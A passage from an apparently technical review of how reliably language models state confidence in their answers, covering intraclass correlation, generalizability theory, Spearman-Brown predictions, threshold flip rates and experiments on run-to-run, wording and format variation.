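The consistency form measures how well the readings preserve the order of the items and the distances between them. Its value does not change if one prompt adds 0.10 to all of that prompt's readings. The absolute-agreement form counts that shift as error because it measures whether the readings have the same values.

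A large gap between consistency and absolute agreement means some prompts raise or lower all their readings. If the variance of prompt averages were 0.0400 instead of 0.0025, consistency would still be 0.64 but absolute agreement would drop to 0.39. An older one-way formula ignores which prompt each reading came from. With two prompts, it would give about 0.24 here, which estimates neither consistency nor absolute agreement. Liljequist and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both measures when there are systematic shifts.

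They also describe an F-test for such shifts, but with many items it detects even very small ones, so the size of $\sigma^2_P$ is more informative. With 1,000 items and prompt averages that vary by a standard deviation of 0.015, the expected F-value is about 11, compared with about 1 without shifts.

An intraclass correlation also depends on what the columns of the table are. If they are all runs of one prompt, the item-by-prompt shifts are the same in every column, and the formula cannot distinguish them from real differences between items. It then gives

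$$\frac{\sigma^2_I+\sigma^2_{IP}}{\sigma^2_I+\sigma^2_{IP}+\sigma^2_R} = \frac{0.0500}{0.0625} = 0.80$$

The same readings therefore have a reliability of 0.80 across runs of one prompt but 0.64 across prompts. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* reports intraclass correlations of 0.60 to 0.98 for survey answers. These correlations measure reliability across runs of one prompt.

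Unlike either form, the within-item standard deviation measures how far a reading is likely to be from the item's expected reading, in units of confidence. For runs of one prompt it is √0.0125, or 0.11. Across prompts it is √(0.0100 + 0.0125) = 0.15, or 0.16 if it includes shifts in the prompt averages. Without those shifts, two readings of the same item under different prompts would differ by about 0.17 on average.

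The two measures can lead to different conclusions because reliability depends on how much the items differ, while the within-item standard deviation does not. If the item variance were 0.0100 instead of 0.0400, reliability across prompts would be only 0.31, even though each reading would be just as noisy.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory divides the single error term of classical test theory into separate sources of error, then uses their estimated sizes to predict how reliable other measurement designs would be. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set out the theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), which Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, calls the most authoritative treatment.

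In the theory, the evaluator first chooses a universe of admissible observations, which consists of all the prompts and runs they would accept as measurements of the same thing. Two evaluators can legitimately choose different universes. An item's universe score is its average reading over the universe to which the evaluator wants to generalize, which is the expected reading defined earlier.

A generalizability study, or G study, then estimates the variance components. A decision study, or D study, uses them to predict the reliability of an average over any number of prompts and runs. If each item gets $n'_P$ prompts with $n'_R$ runs each, the relative error variance is

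$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{IP}}{n'_P} + \frac{\sigma^2_R}{n'_P\,n'_R}$$

and the absolute error variance also includes the shifts that affect all items:

$$\sigma^2(\Delta) = \sigma^2(\delta) + \frac{\sigma^2_P}{n'_P}$$

There is a coefficient for each:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_I}{\sigma^2_I+\sigma^2(\delta)}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_I}{\sigma^2_I+\sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

The relative coefficient, $E\rho^2$, is called the generalizability coefficient, and the absolute coefficient, $\Phi$, is called the index of dependability. For one prompt and one run, they equal the consistency and absolute-agreement forms of the intraclass correlation, respectively. AUROC depends only on the order of the items, so the relative coefficient suits it. The absolute coefficient is better for a fixed threshold or for calibration, because both depend on the level of the readings.

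Applied to the running example, the formulas give:

| Prompts × runs | Readings per item | Relative error variance | Relative reliability | Absolute reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.02250 | 0.64 | 0.615 |
| 1 × 10 | 10 | 0.01125 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 5 × 2 | 10 | 0.00325 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 10 × 1 | 10 | 0.00225 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The last three designs use the same number of readings. Ten runs of one prompt reduce the run variance from 0.0125 to 0.00125 but leave the interaction variance at 0.0100. Even an unlimited number of runs would only raise relative reliability to 0.0400/0.0500 = 0.80, which equals the single-prompt reliability above only by coincidence, because the variances are invented. Adding prompts reduces both the run variance and the interaction variance, so ten prompts with one run each give the highest reliability of the three.

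The single-prompt figure of 0.80 still applies for a developer who will only ever use one prompt and so has no reason to generalize over others. In the theory's terms, the prompt is fixed, and its interaction with the items is part of the universe score. Brennan gives the example of a writing test in which each person writes on three essay topics and two raters grade every essay. The relative coefficient is 0.74 if the topics stand for a larger set, but 0.88 if they are the only topics of interest. The higher figure supports a conclusion about those three topics only.

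Researchers have already applied generalizability theory to language models that grade or label text. For instance, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared seven AI raters with two human raters of Chinese essays and found the human scores more reliable overall.

Kishore's tutorial shows how far the two kinds of reliability can differ, using simulated ratings of 120 written requests by three models, each with four versions of the instructions and five runs per version. Agreement across repeated runs of a single prompt and model was between 0.91 and 0.94, which most researchers would consider excellent. But when prompts and models both counted as sources of error, a single rating had a relative coefficient of 0.74 and an absolute coefficient of 0.67. Five runs of the same prompt and model raised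 the relative coefficient only to 0.78, whereas four ratings spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

High reliability can also come from a shared bias. Kishore built a preference for long answers into the simulated model ratings but not into the human ones. The bias appeared across all prompts and models, so the calculation counted it as a real difference between answers. If a language model gave higher confidence to longer answers under every prompt, whether or not they were right, its reliability would also rise. The overconfident four-item model in the opening section is an extreme case, with a reliability above 0.95 and an ECE of 0.44.

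### The Spearman-Brown formula

An older formula predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of one reading. If a single reading has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ readings has

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.64$ and $k = 10$, the formula gives 6.4/6.76, or 0.95, which matches the design with ten prompts and one run each. This is far too high for ten runs of one prompt, where the true figure is 0.78. The formula assumes that each additional reading has new errors of every kind, but runs of the same prompt share the error from that prompt's interaction with the items.

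The mistake is worse if the evaluator starts from the single-prompt reliability of 0.80, because the formula then predicts 0.98 for ten runs. This is correct for the average under that prompt, but an evaluator who took it as the reliability across prompts would think the readings had almost no error.

Brennan shows a milder failure with the writing test. Doubling the topics from three to six should raise the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.85 according to the Spearman-Brown formula, but the variance components give 0.82. The formula also halves the disagreement between raters about particular people, although the test still has only two raters.

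If every additional reading uses a new prompt, the formula can also be solved for the number of prompts needed. A target reliability of 0.80 requires four times the error variance divided by the item variance, which is 4 × 0.0225/0.0400 = 2.25 in the running example, so three prompts are enough. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) gives the same rule for repeated runs in audits of brand recommendations, with the variances taken from a pilot study. It withdraws the fixed numbers of runs given in an earlier version.

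### What a reliability of 0.64 means for decisions

It is hard to judge from the number alone whether 0.64 is good enough. Suppose a developer shows answers with a confidence above 0.50, the mean in the running example, and withholds the rest. If the prompt averages are equal and the readings are roughly normal, the share of items that change sides between two readings under different prompts is

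$$\frac{\arccos(\rho)}{\pi} = \frac{\arccos(0.64)}{\pi} \approx 0.28$$

More than a quarter of the answers would get a different decision the second time.

The formula has a short geometric proof. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two readings of an item, measured from the mean in standard deviations. Then $y = \rho x + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable independent of $x$. The point $(x, z)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The readings fall on opposite sides of the mean when this direction is in either of two opposite wedges, each with angle $\arccos(\rho)$. Together the wedges cover $2\arccos(\rho)$ of the full $2\pi$, so the probability is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$.

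Even when reliability is high, more items change sides than one might expect. Two runs of the same prompt have a reliability of 0.80, and 20% of the items change sides between them. Averages over ten prompts have a reliability of 0.95, but 10% of the items still change sides between two averages that use separate sets of ten prompts. For single readings, including the shifts in prompt averages raises the share of items that change sides from 28% to 29%.

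The share of decisions that change also depends on the threshold. At 0.80, only about 13% of all items in the running example would cross the threshold between readings, far fewer than at 0.50, because few readings are near 0.80. But of the items above 0.80 on the first reading, about 56% would be below it on the second. A developer who shows only answers with confidence above 0.80 would therefore lose more than half of them by asking again under another prompt.

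### Where the assumptions fail

Confidence must lie between 0 and 1. A normal distribution with the running example's mean and variance would put about 5% of readings outside this range, so the threshold results are approximations. The variance components do not require normal readings, but a single within-item standard deviation is harder to interpret near the ends of the scale, where a reading of 0.95 plus or minus 0.16 would extend to 1.11.

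Another reason verbalized confidence is often far from normally distributed is that many models use only a few values. If a model gave only 0.25 and 0.75, each half the time, a reliability of 0.64 would mean that 18% of items cross 0.50 between readings, instead of the 28% expected under a normal distribution. It is safer to count these changes directly and use the formula only when there are too few repeated readings to count. For short scales with many ratings at the ends, Kishore also recommends checking the results against an ordinal model, which uses the order of the response options without assuming they are equally spaced. Converting confidence to log-odds removes the bounds but fails for readings of exactly 0 or 1.

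The run variance of 0.0125 is an average over items. Every item could have this variance, or half could have no variance and the other half a variance of 0.0250. Reliability is the same in both cases, but in the second case the within-item standard deviation of 0.11 is wrong for every item.

Large differences of this kind occur in practice. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied generalizability theory to models that judge whether a response is safe. The variance between repeated runs was 0.001 for responses giving specialized advice and 0.033 for responses about sex crimes. Although these are safety judgments, there is no obvious reason for noise in confidence readings to be more uniform across items. An evaluator can check by plotting each item's standard deviation against its mean, which would also show whether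 the spread narrows near 0 and 1.

The formulas assume that the tested prompts are a random sample of all admissible prompts. In practice they are not, because an evaluator writes a handful or has a language model paraphrase one. If the paraphrases are nearly identical, the estimates of $\sigma^2_P$ and $\sigma^2_{IP}$ will be too small. If some of them change the task, both estimates will be too large. Messing therefore requires prompt variants to have the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. By this rule, changing from percentages to verbal labels would create a separate condition, not another draw.

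A small sample of prompts gives little information about $\sigma^2_P$, even if it is random. If an evaluator measured the averages of five prompts without error and found a variance of 0.0025, the 95% confidence interval would still run from 0.0009 to 0.021. In Kishore's simulation, which has four prompts, the estimate is 0.053 and the interval runs from 0.016 to 0.996. The interaction is much easier to estimate because every item contributes to it. In the same simulation, its estimate is 0.052 and its interval runs from 0.041 to 0.068. An evaluation's estimate of relative reliability can therefore be fairly precise even when its estimate of absolute reliability is very imprecise.

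Repeated runs are not always independent. Some providers store responses and return the stored copy when the same prompt arrives again. Lin advises researchers to account for this in retests, because identical copies would make the run variance zero however noisy the model is. If the evaluator collects the runs weeks apart, the model may change between them, which adds the difference between versions to the run variance. Randomizing the order of prompts and runs within a short period prevents most of this, and recording the model version and time of each reading lets the evaluator check for the rest.

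## How much confidence readings move in experiments

A full reliability estimate needs several readings of each item under each of several prompts, and few experiments on language models have collected them. Most change one thing, such as the run, the wording or the response format, and report a single statistic. Their results range from near-perfect agreement to none, partly because the experiments measure different things.

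### Repeated runs of one prompt

The most useful data on repeated runs come from *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025). They generated 10,000 yes/no questions by combining facts from the public database Wikidata, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o the questions six times at temperature 0. Each reply contained an answer, the reasoning and facts behind it, and then a probability that the answer was correct.

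The averages barely changed. GPT-3.5 had a mean confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.35 in every round, and GPT-4o's mean confidence was always 0.93 or 0.94.

Single readings changed more. For each pair of rounds, Sun and colleagues give the standard deviation of the differences in confidence, which is typically 0.040 for GPT-3.5. A difference contains the errors of two readings, so dividing by √2 gives a within-item standard deviation of 0.028. The readings themselves have a standard deviation of 0.045, which gives a reliability of 1 − 0.040²/(2 × 0.045²), or 0.60. The same calculation for all pairs of rounds gives:

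| Model and rounds compared | SD of differences | Within-item SD | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all pairs | 0.039 to 0.042 | 0.028 to 0.030 | 0.56 to 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, pairs within December 2024 | 0.028 to 0.031 | 0.020 to 0.022 | 0.86 to 0.89 |
| GPT-4o, pairs that include the first or last round | 0.035 to 0.039 | 0.025 to 0.028 | 0.75 to 0.81 |

GPT-3.5's readings typically moved by only about 0.03, but its reliability is low because it gave nearly all its answers a similar confidence. In the running example, repeated runs have a reliability of 0.80 even though their within-item standard deviation is 0.11, about four times GPT-3.5's typical movement.

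GPT-4o's confidence readings were more repeatable within December than over longer periods. A change in the model between rounds is a likely explanation, though different server conditions could also have contributed. The model answered each question anew in every round, so part of the extra movement may reflect changed answers rather than measurement error. Between two December rounds, about 1% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, compared with about 4% when one of the rounds was the first or the last. If confidence moved by 0.10 with each such change, the additional changes would explain more than half of the increase in the variance of the differences. Having the model rate the same fixed answers in every round would have shown whether changed answers contributed to the extra movement.

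Still, most of the movement in these data is probably measurement error, because the models usually gave the same answer each time. GPT-3.5 received the same mark in all six rounds on 88% of the questions and GPT-4o on 92%, and on a yes/no question the same mark means the same answer.

Other reports of stability are harder to use. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) had models predict how much confidence climate scientists had expressed in statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, on a scale from "low" to "very high". They ran the task several times at temperature 1 and describe the results for each statement as "largely consistent across runs", but give no statistic. A model could also make these predictions consistently and still give erratic confidence in its own answers.

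*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0, a model's mean stated confidence stayed near 50%, while the agreement between its repeated answers fell from 66% to 30%. The flat mean is good evidence that temperature did not make the model more or less confident overall, but it doesn't show whether confidence on single items changed. Confidence could rise by 20 points on half the items and fall by 20 points on the other half without changing the mean.

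### Why outputs vary at temperature 0

GPT-3.5's and GPT-4o's readings moved even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the next token with the highest score. At that setting, the output can change between runs only if the scores change.

The scores can differ slightly because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Real hardware keeps more digits but performs a huge number of additions for each token, many of them in parallel. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) explains that a provider may spread requests over several servers or processors with varying loads, which changes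 the order of execution and sometimes the result.

Such differences usually have no effect, because one token is much more likely than the others. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. A long reply has many places where this can happen. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the model wrote out its reasoning before it stated a confidence, so a small change early in the reasoning could lead to a different stated confidence.

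Verbalized confidence can also magnify the difference. If "80" and "90" have almost the same score, a tiny change in those scores can switch the stated number from one to the other, which moves the reading by 0.10. Token confidence doesn't jump like this when the answer stays the same, which fits the very small differences that Kim and Kang found.

Lin warns about unannounced updates, and some services also don't offer temperature 0. For example, the service Meyer and colleagues used to access Claude Sonnet 5 rejects any explicit temperature setting.

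Even a perfectly repeatable reading at temperature 0 would give little information about other settings. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.55 to "90" and 0.45 to "80". It would state 0.90 on practically every run at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its answers would vary between 0.90 and 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The within-item figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are therefore probably too low for users who run the models at their default temperature.

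### New wording for the same answer

The rewording test by Meyer and colleagues avoids the problem of changing answers by keeping each model's answers fixed. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 first answered 100 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The experimenters checked every apparent error by hand and dropped one question with a disputed answer. In a separate call, each model then gave the probability that its own answer was true, which serves as the baseline. The experimenters then asked about the same 99 answers in two other ways. In one, they paraphrased the request and asked for the probability of being correct on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other, they asked for the probability of being incorrect and subtracted it from one.

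| Model | New request | Mean change | Answers that changed by 0.20 or more | Answers that crossed 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9 of 99 | 9 of 99 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Reversed | 0.043 | 4 of 99 | 4 of 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 6 of 99 | 4 of 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reversed | 0.066 | 7 of 99 | 6 of 99 |

For DeepSeek, the reversed question caused about half as much change as the paraphrase, though one might expect it to cause more. The counts are too small to support much of a conclusion about either request. The 95% interval is about 5% to 16% when 9 of 99 answers cross the threshold, and about 2% to 10% when 4 of 99 do.

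Meyer and colleagues also did not repeat the baseline request as a control, so the changes they measured include any variation between runs. This matters more for Sonnet, which ran at the provider's default temperature, than for DeepSeek, which ran at temperature 0. Some of Sonnet's mean change of 0.053 to 0.066 might have occurred without any rewording.

These changes are considerably smaller than in the running example, where two readings under different prompts differ by about 0.17 on average. If the changes were roughly normal and the new request did not shift all the readings together, means of 0.043 to 0.084 would correspond to a within-item standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.07. Harder questions might well produce more movement, since both models answered more than 90% of these trivia questions correctly and confidence is likely to vary less on easy questions.

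At least for DeepSeek, the timing of the confidence request mattered more than its wording. When DeepSeek gave its confidence in the same reply as its answer, its ECE was 0.029 and its accuracy was 0.909. Mean confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at least 0.88. When DeepSeek was asked about the same answers in a separate call, its mean confidence was 0.776. This drop of at least 0.10 was larger than the mean change under either rewording.

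In *Look It Up*, confidence scores from two prompt wordings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, about the same with web search on and off. If the two wordings are equally noisy, their correlation estimates reliability, which would be fairly high here. But the wordings are very similar. One told the model to rate its confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and the other told it to accompany the answer with a confidence score in the same range.

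### Changing the response format

The lowest agreement comes from changes of format. Ghosh and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions and mathematics problems. Each model received 500 questions from each of six sets, and the experimenters collected confidence in three ways:

- **Format A:** a whole number from 0 to 100.
- **Format B:** one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the experimenters converted to probabilities.
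- **Format C:** a choice between answering and passing, where a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0.

Before the experiment, they registered a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 between each pair of formats, as a test of whether confidence is a stable property of the model. None of the pairs came close:

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
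| Number and choice | −0.069 |
| Label and choice | 0.247 |

Format C is the hardest to compare with the others because it has only two outcomes and measures a decision, which could reflect caution as well as confidence. Under its scoring rule, answering with probability $p$ of being correct earns $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points on average, so a model should answer whenever $p$ is above two thirds. The models stated at least 90 in format A for 13,121 of 15,000 questions, yet passed on 26.8% of these in format C. If they had understood the scoring and meant the number as a probability, they would have answered all of them.

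Numbers and labels are meant to express the same judgment, so the low correlation between them is harder to dismiss. The models gave only one number for each question, so some of the disagreement could be noise between runs. The experiment therefore shows that one reading predicts the other poorly, but not how much of the disagreement is due to the format.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* compares confidence reported as a number from 0 to 100 with confidence reported using ten labels in larger models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B). The two readings of the same answers were partially correlated. The labels better predicted whether the Gemma models would later withhold their answers, while the numbers were better predictors for GPT-4o and Qwen. An evaluator who used one format for all four models would therefore have measured some of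 them better than others.

### High agreement in *Beyond Confidence*

These results seem to conflict with those of Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*. In their main experiments, models solved a task and then rated themselves from 1 to 10 on seven dimensions, including effort, ability and confidence. To check the ratings, they had four models solve a small, representative set of tasks again under two changed conditions. In one, the model rated a single dimension instead of all seven. In the other, ten phrases from "not at all" to "completely" replaced the numbers. The intraclass correlations for confidence, in the absolute-agreement form, were:

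| Model | Rated alone or with the other dimensions | Numbers or phrases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 mini | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 3 30B (reasoning) | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The figures are reliabilities of single readings, like the 0.64 in the running example, only if each row of the underlying tables was an item. If each row was a whole task, they describe averages over many items, in which most of the noise cancels. Suppose items within a task have a variance of 0.0100, errors have a variance of 0.0225, and task averages have a variance of 0.0200. Single readings within a task would then have a reliability of only 0.31, but averages over 50 items would have a reliability of 0.98.

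Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe their figures as means across sub-tasks and do not say directly whether they correlated items or task averages. They probably calculated a correlation over the items of each task and then averaged the results. They explain that they avoided rank correlations because ratings within a single task can cluster at one end of the scale and produce many ties, which would not matter if they had compared only task averages. The average could still hide a task with much lower agreement.

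The agreement is impressive if it was calculated across individual items, because the models solved every task again, and changed answers and noise between runs could both have lowered it. The method also doesn't automatically give high values, since self-esteem ratings given as numbers and as phrases agreed at only 0.55 to 0.61.

But the changes were mild. The confidence question had the same wording whether it appeared alone or after the other six, so the first comparison tests only whether the other questions interfere. In the second comparison, the ten phrases correspond one to one to the ten numbers. And with only ten possible ratings, a small change in confidence often leaves the rating unchanged.

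### Possible reasons for the differences

| Study | Models | Items | Held fixed | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | 10,000 | Question and prompt | Run | Within-item SD 0.020 to 0.030 |
| Meyer and colleagues | DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 | 99 | Question and answer | Wording of request | Mean change 0.043 to 0.084 |
| *Look It Up* | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet | 100 | Question | Wording of request | Correlation 0.84 to 0.88 |
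| Ghosh and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B | 3,000 per model | Question | Response format | Rank correlation −0.07 to 0.25 |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Four models, 30B and larger where known | A few tasks, 32 to 150 items each | Question | Other ratings, or numbers to phrases | Intraclass correlation 0.78 to 0.96 |

The widest gap is between the last two rows, and model size could explain part of it. Xia and colleagues found that larger models gave more consistent confidence when the request changed its scale or replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". *Beyond Confidence* also gives indirect evidence that size matters. In most of the larger models, effort ratings fell as ability ratings rose, as one would expect if the models interpreted both questions correctly. In the smallest models, such as Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, the two ratings rose together, as if the models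 were giving one general rating to everything. The consistency checks did not include these small models. Size alone doesn't fully explain the gap, however, because the Qwen2.5 models also belong to an older generation.

The format changes also differed, since moving from ten numbers to ten matching phrases is easier for a model than moving from a number to a decision with penalties. The fairest comparison is between the number and the five labels, and even there the rank correlation for the Qwen2.5 models was only 0.126.

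A third reason is the choice of statistic. Suppose a model rates 100 invented items in two formats. Ten items get 0.20 in both, and the other 90 get either 0.90 or 1.00 at random, independently in each format. The intraclass correlation is about 0.96, because the gap between 0.20 and the other ratings is much larger than the noise. The rank correlation is only about 0.33, because it gives the random order of the 90 confident answers as much weight as the gap. The same readings could therefore be reported as showing excellent or poor agreement. Since most of the Qwen2.5 readings were at 90 or above, this effect could account for part of their low correlation. The choice of statistic cannot explain why so many of the questions with high stated confidence led to a pass.

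The experiments also measured different sources of variation. Repeated runs of GPT-4o at temperature 0 gave a within-item standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03. The figure was roughly 0.04 to 0.07 for new wordings in the test by Meyer and colleagues, and 0.087 for the more varied requests of Xia and colleagues. This suggests that changing the request moves confidence more than repeating it does, but the models and questions also differed. Measuring both effects on the same items would be a much better test. Conditions outside the request can matter too. Reiter and colleagues found lower confidence for tweets that models labeled in batches of six.

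### The lack of data on recent frontier models

None of these experiments reports the variance components of confidence for a recent frontier model. The best evidence on repeated runs comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old. The rewording test on Claude Sonnet 5 covers a recent model, but it has only 99 items and no repeated baseline. ConfidenceBench includes repeated runs of models such as Claude Opus 4.6, but its published standard deviations are for whole scores.

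The closest substitute is research in which models play the part of survey respondents. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes a test in which 31 models answered a questionnaire for the same 30 simulated people 20 times, with a new random seed each time. The intraclass correlations over repeated runs had a median of 0.87:

| Model | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.93 |
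| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.52 |

Model size does not reliably predict how repeatable a model's confidence readings are. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the smaller models were less repeatable, but a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters was among the least repeatable of all.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* reports a similar pattern across 340 simulated respondents and ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had reliabilities of 0.97 to 0.98 on both survey questions, while GPT-5.4 mini reached 0.77 on one and 0.60 on the other. A single reliability figure for a model can therefore mislead even when the prompt and settings stay the same.

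Confidence readings from the same models could be less repeatable than these survey answers. Each simulated respondent has a description, such as age and political affiliation, that makes particular answers more likely and makes respondents differ from one another. A request for confidence contains no such description. If a model reports confidence near 0.95 for most of its answers, its reliability could be low even with very little noise, as it was for GPT-3.5.

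## When readings crowd near the top of the scale

GPT-3.5's readings had low reliability even though they changed very little between runs. This is an example of what statisticians call restriction of range. When items hardly differ, even a small error is large compared with the differences between them.

Suppose a model's readings are all close to 0.95. The items' expected readings have a standard deviation of 0.02, and so do repeated readings of a single item. Then

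$$\text{reliability} = \frac{0.02^2}{0.02^2+0.02^2} = 0.50$$

Two readings of the same item differ by about 0.02 on average, which few users would notice, but half of the variance in readings is noise. Here is this model (crowded A) with the running example and two more invented models, assuming roughly normal readings and no shifts in the prompt averages:

| Model | SD between items | Within-item SD | Mean difference between two readings | Reliability | Items that cross the mean |
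|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, across prompts | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 28% |
| Crowded A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Crowded B | 0.0075 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 46% |
| Crowded C | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.94 | 11% |

Whether the within-item standard deviation, an absolute statistic, or reliability, a relative one, matters more depends on how the readings are used. A developer who shows every answer with a confidence above 0.80 would make the same decisions each time with any of the crowded models. But if the developer sent the least confident tenth of the answers to a person for checking, only about a third of those selected with crowded A would be selected again on a second reading.

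If a model reports a confidence of exactly 0.95 every time, its within-item standard deviation is zero and its reliability is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

### High robustness and low rank agreement

Xia and colleagues measured a robustness of 0.98 to 0.99 for verbalized confidence, so readings of an item typically varied by 0.01 to 0.02 across equivalent prompts. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no rank agreement between three response formats. These results can both hold because robustness measures the absolute size of the changes in readings, while a correlation depends on their size relative to the differences between items. For example, Crowded B would have a robustness of 0.98 but a correlation of only 0.12 between two prompts.

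Readings probably crowded near the top of the scale in both experiments. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, 87% of the numeric responses were at 90 or above. The calibration scores from Xia and colleagues suggest similar crowding. On PopQA, verbalized confidence had an average ECE of 0.61 and an average Brier score of 0.59. A model would get these scores if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.93 and was right 32% of the time. On the much easier SciQ, the averages were 0.15 and 0.17, which fit a constant confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 82%. The match is only suggestive, since the scores are averages over 11 models, but it would mean that confidence was only 4 percentage points lower on PopQA than on SciQ, while accuracy was 50 points lower.

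One example shows how crowding can produce a perfect robustness score. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly answered that oxidation occurs at the anode and gave a confidence of 0.95 under all ten prompts. P(True) for the same answer was 1.00 under five of the prompts and 0.00 under the other five. The constant 0.95 might reflect a stable estimate, or the model might output 0.95 for most answers.

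Low reliability also limits how strongly two formats can correlate. As *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains, a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. When both measures are noisy, the limit is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two formats with reliabilities of 0.50 could therefore correlate at 0.50 at most, even if their expected readings matched perfectly. They would fail Ghosh and colleagues' minimum of 0.60, although the limit applies only approximately to the rank correlations for which that minimum was set.

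The results partly fit this explanation. The two comparisons that involved the crowded 0–100 format gave the lowest correlations. But even the highest correlation, between labels and the answer-or-pass choice, was only 0.247, and it didn't involve that format. Noise alone would not explain the negative correlation between numbers and the answer-or-pass choice (95% interval from −0.111 to −0.030), because noise pulls a correlation toward zero without making it negative.

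The experiments also varied different things. Xia and colleagues got their high scores by rewording only the instruction to answer, and robustness was lower when they varied the request for confidence. Models with up to 32 billion parameters had particular trouble with a multiple-choice list of phrases, and all the models Ghosh and colleagues tested were much smaller than that. Crowding is therefore probably only part of the explanation. Collecting each format twice for the same items would show how large a part, because noise lowers the correlation within a format as well as between formats.

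### A validity screen of small models

In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) tested how common crowding is in small models. Seven models answered 524 trivia questions at temperature 0, stating their confidence once as a number from 0 to 100 and once as one of ten labels. Cacioli preregistered the hypotheses and criteria and borrowed the method from personality testing, where examiners check for uniform or careless responding before interpreting the scores.

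The screen counts a confidence of 0.50 or more as high. It classifies a combination of model and format as invalid in any of these cases:

- The model uses fewer than three different values, or more than 95% of its readings are on the same side of 0.50.
- At least 95% of wrong answers have high confidence.
- At least half of right answers have low confidence.
- Low confidence is more common among right answers than among wrong ones.

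The last three criteria also require a confidence interval that makes chance an unlikely explanation. If too few answers fall into any of the four groups (right or wrong, high or low), the data count as insufficient.

None of the 14 combinations passed. All seven models were invalid when they gave their confidence as numbers. Their confidence was 95 or higher for an average of 91.7% of answers, with a range from 72.4% to 96.8%, although only 59% to 76% of the answers were right. When they used labels, one combination was invalid and six had insufficient data. The label results provide little evidence about crowding, because the label prompt disrupted the answers. Accuracy fell below 5% in five models, and most replies from the other two were unusable. The prompt's instruction to give no reasoning or explanation may have contributed.

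The ceiling rates are stronger evidence than the verdicts. A November revision of *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026), the paper describing the screen, reports that the verdict on 0–100 confidence depends heavily on the cut point. Most models are invalid at a cut point of 50, but most pass at 90 to 95. The revision also withdraws a validation cited in the April experiment, because that validation tested the screen against a result computed from the same items and confidence judgments.

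Neither paper measures reliability, since each item has only one reading per format. But when more than nine in ten readings are at 95 or above, there is little room for readings to differ between items.

### Changing the scale

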